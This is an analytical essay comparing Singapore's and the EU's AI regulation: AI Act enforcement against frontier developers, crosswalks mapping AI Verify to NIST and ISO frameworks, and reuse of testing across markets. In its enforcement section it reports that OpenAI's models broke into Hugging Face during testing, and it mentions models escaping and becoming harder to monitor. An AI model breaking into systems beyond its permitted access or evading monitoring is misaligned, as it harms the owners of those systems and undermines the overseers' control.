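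No AI law requires the developer to file a notification, appoint a representative or run a safety test to serve the Singapore customers. General law still applies. For example, the Personal Data Protection Act covers organisations that handle personal data in Singapore even if they have no office there.

Singapore influences the developer mostly through the pressure from buyers that Lim counts on. If a bank builds a loan-approval tool on the model, the financial regulator can ask how the bank tested it, and the bank can ask the developer for evidence. This works well for failures that appear in use, such as unfair loan decisions, because the bank can test for them and the regulator knows whom to question.

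Someone in a third country could also use the same model to attack a Singapore hospital's computers, even if the hospital never bought the model and no company in Singapore deployed it. Lim, who supports Singapore's approach, concedes that such an attack "may lack a readily identifiable Singapore-based deployer or clear sectoral owner". He lists it, along with failures in the underlying model, among the risks that are hardest to address through "deployer-centred" assurance. These risks fall to the cyber and security agencies, or to future legislation.

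This is a large concession, because such risks are the main reason the EU has separate rules for frontier models. Singapore might still be able to regulate the developer. Lim notes that designated providers of the digital infrastructure behind essential services can already face codes, standards and incident-reporting duties, wherever they host the service. Parliament could try something similar for models. Lim also raises a harder problem, which is that a developer might leave a market as small as Singapore's rather than change its model for it.

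Singapore may benefit from the EU's rules. If a developer adds a safeguard to satisfy the AI Office and sells the same model everywhere, the safeguard also protects a hospital in Singapore that uses the model. But Singapore has no right to see the test results, which the AI Office must keep confidential. The developer's duty under the EU's rules concerns risks to the EU, so the developer could meet it without considering how the model might affect Singapore.

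### The EU's first four months of enforcement

Providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Two weeks before that, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. His complaint points to a weakness in any reporting duty, since the authority depends on the company to recognise an incident and disclose it promptly.

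The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. His firm acts as the EU representative of model providers, so he saw the move to formal requests from the companies' side. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, which gives it sources of information besides the developers.

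In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and both had already supplied documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found those documents insufficient. Singapore's agencies would have had to accept what the companies offered or find a power to demand more in another law.

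The office asked more questions in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the two companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

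Any investigation will have to settle whether the Act covers incidents during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official answered that the AI Office would not police testing, but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both views.

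The Act's wording partly supports each reading. The duty in Article 55 covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, which suggests that it applies to some of what happens before release. Yet only providers of general-purpose models owe that duty, and a model still in testing falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model. Scannell's reading therefore seems stronger for a model that the company never releases, and the Commission's for one that later goes on sale. The Code slightly supports the Commission's reading, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should manage risks during development too.

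Staffing may limit the office as much as the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 people. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. Uuk summarises an open letter from several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including figures for compute and test results.

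The EU is further behind on high-risk systems, which national authorities will mostly supervise. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point, but 高 notes that only 8 of the 27 had done so by March 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

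The first date applies to the recruitment software in the earlier example. Until then, its maker can sell it to the German employer without the conformity assessment or the signed declaration. Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act should take effect at about the same time, so for now neither the EU nor Singapore applies its new rules to the software.

### Singapore's enforcement record

Lim gives three examples of Singapore enforcing its existing laws, but none shows that Singapore has penalised anyone for how they built or used AI.

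| Area | What the authorities did | Was AI involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Penalties totalling S$1 million in the SingHealth case | No; hackers stole patient records in 2018 |
| Finance | S$27.45 million in penalties across nine institutions in July 2025 | No; the cases concerned controls against money laundering |
| Online harms | A directive to Meta in September 2025 over impersonation scams, then three more to Meta, Apple and Google by early 2026 | Lim does not say |

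The online-harms cases resulted in orders to act rather than fines. They are still the most relevant cases for frontier developers because the recipients were large foreign companies. However, the orders concerned harm on services that those companies run and that people in Singapore use directly. An order to test a model's hacking capabilities before release would need a different legal basis.

The financial penalties average about S$3 million per institution and come from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks continuously, so banks have a reason to take its AI guidance seriously. The authority consulted on AI risk-management guidelines in November 2025 and has now issued them, and firms must meet its expectations by 7 October 2027, according to Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026). That is eight weeks before the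 EU's high-risk duties start to apply to credit scoring. A Singapore bank may therefore have to answer for its AI sooner than a German bank does under the AI Act, though to a supervisor applying guidelines rather than under a statute written for AI.

The guidelines are for financial institutions, so they do not solve the problem of the hospital and the distant attacker. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's proposal of 28 October comes closer. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026), he suggested that interested parties and countries could jointly launch a pilot for reporting AI incidents, and recommended starting with a "practical and flexible approach". A pilot could give Singapore early warning of failures in models that nobody in the country deploys. But it would depend on developers voluntarily reporting failures in their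 own products, unless participating countries made reporting compulsory.

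## Whether testing in one system counts in another

A company that has tested its AI system in Singapore would rather not repeat the tests for every foreign market. Singapore has tried to help with crosswalks, tables that match items in AI Verify to those in a US framework and an international standard. None seems to cover the AI Act, and no crosswalk could replace the Act's own procedures, but a company could still reuse much of its testing.

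### How the crosswalks work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF) in January 2023. It is voluntary, like AI Verify, but it guides an organisation's handling of AI risk in general, whereas AI Verify examines a particular system and the practices around it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* describes the framework's four functions. For the maker of the recruitment software in the earlier example, they would mean roughly this:

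- **Govern:** set policies, decide who answers for the software, and control risks from suppliers.
- **Map:** work out who will use the software, whom it will affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** choose suitable metrics, test the software and keep tracking the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to tackle first, act on them and plan for failures.

NIST divides the functions in its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) into 19 categories. *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and AI Verify*, which NIST and IMDA developed together and NIST published in October 2023, lists the related AI Verify checks for each category. For example, GOVERN 5 calls for "robust engagement with relevant AI actors", meaning the people and organisations involved with a system. Its row in the crosswalk has nine entries under seven principles.

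| AI Verify principle | Entries for GOVERN 5 | What the principle covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1.2.4 | Informing the people affected |
| Safety | 4.5.4 | Assessing and reducing known risks |
| Robustness | 6.3 | Coping with unexpected input |
| Fairness | 7.2, 7.4.2, 7.7 | Avoiding unintended bias |
| Data governance | 8.3.1 | The source and quality of data |
| Accountability | 9.1.1 | Management oversight during development |
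| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 11.1 | Good outcomes for people and the planet |

A three-part number, such as 9.1.1, identifies a single process check, while a two-part number, such as 7.2, covers every check under that heading. To show it meets GOVERN 5, the maker would therefore have to collect records from throughout its AI Verify report.

GOVERN 5 maps to many checks, and each check can map to several categories. Accountability 9.1.1 also appears under GOVERN 4, and Transparency 1.2.4 appears by number in six of the 19 rows. A "yes" on either check does not complete any NIST category.

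NIST and IMDA left AI Verify's technical tests out of the crosswalk because the RMF has no testing software to match them with. A company that follows the RMF can still use the test results. One of NIST's suggested fairness metrics is the equal opportunity difference, the gap between groups in the share of suitable people a system accepts. In the earlier example, that gap is 10 percentage points, and AI Verify's fairness test provides the figures used to calculate it.

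IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) extends the mapping to NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement that suggests actions for managing the technology's risks. This crosswalk is much more detailed: it lists more than 200 suggested actions separately and matches most of them to one AI Verify check each.

The detail makes the match look more exact than it is. IMDA pairs one check, Accountability 9.10.1, with 19 different actions, and a single "yes" cannot show that a company has done all 19. NIST warns on its *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists both tables, that a listing does not imply that either resource "comprehensively covers the contents of the other".

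The third table, AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* from 2024, maps AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Some matches are close, such as the one between the standard's controls on data and AI Verify's data governance checks. Others are loose, and the foundation matches all five of the standard's controls on resources, including computing power and staff, to one general heading outside the 11 principles.

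This table may have more commercial value than the NIST ones, because outside auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. A company could use its AI Verify records to prepare for a certificate that foreign customers recognise.

### What counts under the AI Act

Neither Singapore nor the EU seems to have published a mapping from AI Verify to the AI Act. The AI Verify Foundation lists both NIST crosswalks on its website but nothing for the Act. That list is incomplete, however, since it also omits the foundation's own ISO table. NIST related its framework to the Act in January 2023, 18 months before the EU published the final text.

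A company that tried to link two crosswalks, from AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001 and from there to the Act, would have trouble with the second. The European Commission says the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not fit the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) find the NIST route no better because, in their view, the RMF offers high-level guidance that does not match EU legal duties.

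An official crosswalk to the Act would help a company file its evidence under the right article, but it would not show that the evidence was good enough. The recruitment software's fairness results, for example, clearly belong under the Act's rules on bias, but they might help an authority prove that the software breaks those rules. The Act's conformity assessment determines whether a product meets its requirements. AI Verify has no pass mark, so a company can complete every check and still have a product that fails those requirements.

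European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, under the AI Act, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees then has to prove that the company does not meet them.

The first such standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* dates the draft, prEN 18286, to 30 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version in July 2026, and that the presumption became available on 14 October, when the Commission cited the standard.

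The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and EN 18286 covers only one of them. It sets out how a provider should organise and document its work, but a well-organised provider can still build a biased product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that "This standard changes everything".

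All the standards except EN 18286 were still in development in October 2026. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a European Parliament briefing, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

A provider does not have to use a harmonised standard. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, explains that a provider can instead cite other frameworks in its technical documentation as supporting evidence. It then gets no presumption of conformity and must itself show how each framework's contents relate to the Act's requirements. An AI Verify report would be supporting evidence of this kind.

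### An exporter with an AI Verify report

If the maker of the recruitment software had a full AI Verify report, it could reuse much of the report when selling to the German employer after the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

| AI Act requirement | What the maker can reuse | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Data and bias | Fairness results; records of where the data came from | Check that the data represent applicants in Germany, and look for discrimination that EU law prohibits |
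| Accuracy and robustness | Results of tests with unexpected inputs | Justify the level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and cover cybersecurity |
| Risk management | Existing risk assessments | Extend them to the software's whole life and keep them current |
| Human oversight | Records of who can override the software | Give the German recruiter controls that work in practice |
| Logging | Records of data and model versions | Make the product log events automatically during use |
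| Technical documentation | Written answers and supporting files | Reorganise them by legal requirement and fill the gaps |
| Quality management | Documents on who is responsible | Set up a full system, probably under EN 18286 |

The largest gaps are likely to be in quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. Buscemi and colleagues add these four headings to seven from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines when they sort the Act's high-risk duties, because lists of principles represent the four only partly. AI Verify is also a list of principles. According to the standards body BSI, a quality management system must cover design, testing, monitoring after sale and the control of changes, among other things, and a test report on one product gives little evidence about most of these.

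If the maker retrains the software on German CVs, its Singapore test results describe a different model, and it has to run the tests again. Retraining after the sale can also trigger a new conformity assessment. VDE, a German engineering association, notes an exception for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance, so a maker that expects to retrain every year should include those plans in its first assessment.

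The next steps have no equivalent in AI Verify. They include the conformity assessment, the signed declaration and the appointment of a representative in the EU. The maker carries out the assessment itself, so the engineers who ran the Singapore tests can put their results directly into the EU file.

A maker of medical devices or some biometric systems would have a harder time, because it needs a notified body. The AI Verify Foundation has begun to accredit independent testing firms in Singapore. Their reports could go into the technical file, but Singaporean accreditation does not make them notified bodies. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, an assessor established outside the EU can do that work only if its country has an agreement with the EU. Its *Recital 127* page shows that lawmakers wanted the Commission to pursue such agreements.

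Singapore has much less need to recognise testing done for the EU. A German company selling the same kind of software in Singapore doesn't need an AI Verify report, and its customer there can accept the file it prepared for the EU.

### Whether crosswalks save money

In *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023), what is now Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) said the first NIST crosswalk had made the two countries' frameworks "interoperable" and would reduce compliance costs. The AI Verify Foundation said in 2025 that the second crosswalk would make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries, but neither organization gave figures.

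The Future of Privacy Forum goes further and writes that the crosswalk's practical relevance for companies active in both countries "cannot be overstated", but it gives no example of a company that saved time or money. Some saving is plausible, because the crosswalk already compares the two documents line by line and a company need not pay its lawyers to do so. The company must still gather the evidence, which is probably more expensive.

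Promising lower compliance costs is also odd when both frameworks are voluntary. A company that needs neither framework saves the most by using neither, and a crosswalk might even raise its spending by leading it to adopt the second. The claim makes more sense where large customers require one framework or the other. Researchers could easily test it by comparing how many hours similar companies spend on the second framework with and without the crosswalk.

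For the EU market, the saving comes from reusing test results, and an exporter can do that without a crosswalk.

### The EU-Singapore arrangement on AI safety

The two governments do have a direct agreement to work together on testing. MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) announced an administrative arrangement on 20 November of that year. It brings together IMDA, Singapore's AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University, the Commission's digital department and the AI Office. They agreed to cooperate in six areas:

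- exchanging information and good practice;
- jointly testing general-purpose models for their capabilities, limits and risks;
- developing tools and benchmarks;
- working on standards for general-purpose AI;
- researching AI safety;
- sharing views on new trends.

The announcement does not commit either government to accept the other's test results. The arrangement also does little for makers of recruitment software, because it focuses on general-purpose models.

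Results from the arrangement are hard to find. A year later, MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* (2025) reported that the two sides had "reaffirmed the willingness to implement" it and intended to keep exploring exchanges on how to evaluate language models, including Singapore's SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. The statement lists no completed joint test or shared benchmark. Singapore and the EU both belong to an international network of AI safety institutes and may have tested models together there, but if they had bilateral results, they would normally have mentioned them.

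The work on standards may matter more than the joint testing. According to Marcelin, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. So Singapore still has time to contribute ideas before the EU settles on its methods. The Commission says that European standards rely on international ones where these fit the Act, so a testing method that Singapore helped get into an ISO standard could eventually count in the EU.

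According to the joint statement, the Commission and ASEAN have produced a guide to help companies comply with both their sets of standard contract clauses for sending personal data abroad. A similar guide to AI Verify and the AI Act would be a more useful kind of crosswalk. It would not replace the conformity assessment, but a company could rely on it with more confidence than on a table of its own.

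### Singapore's use of evidence from the EU

Singapore can also learn from what EU regulation makes companies do. On 31 August 2026, the EU placed ChatGPT under its strictest online-safety rules. Chee (2026) reported in *EU landmark rules for ChatGPT give Singapore the blueprint* that several experts thought this would help Singapore regulate. Dirk Hartung, a law professor at Singapore Management University, argued that companies "will have a hard time arguing that they cannot deploy the same tools" in Singapore. The lawyer Ben Chester Cheong said foreign measures such as age checks and safer default settings provide useful evidence, which Singapore would probably weigh alongside its own experience.

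These rules come from the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, while the AI Act borrows its method from product safety law. The experts were mainly discussing how to protect children from harmful content, and Singapore was already working toward similar protections. Since April 2026, it has required app stores to stop under-18s from downloading apps meant for adults.

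Hartung argues that age checks are feasible in Singapore because a company that runs them in Europe can run them there too. Whether the checks protect children is a separate question, which the EU could not yet have answered for ChatGPT because it had been under the rules for less than a week when Chee's article appeared.

The same reasoning could apply to frontier models. A developer that has already tested a model's hacking skills for the AI Office could hardly tell Singapore that such tests are impossible or that sharing the results would cost too much. Singapore would still have to ask the developer for them, and at present the developer could refuse.
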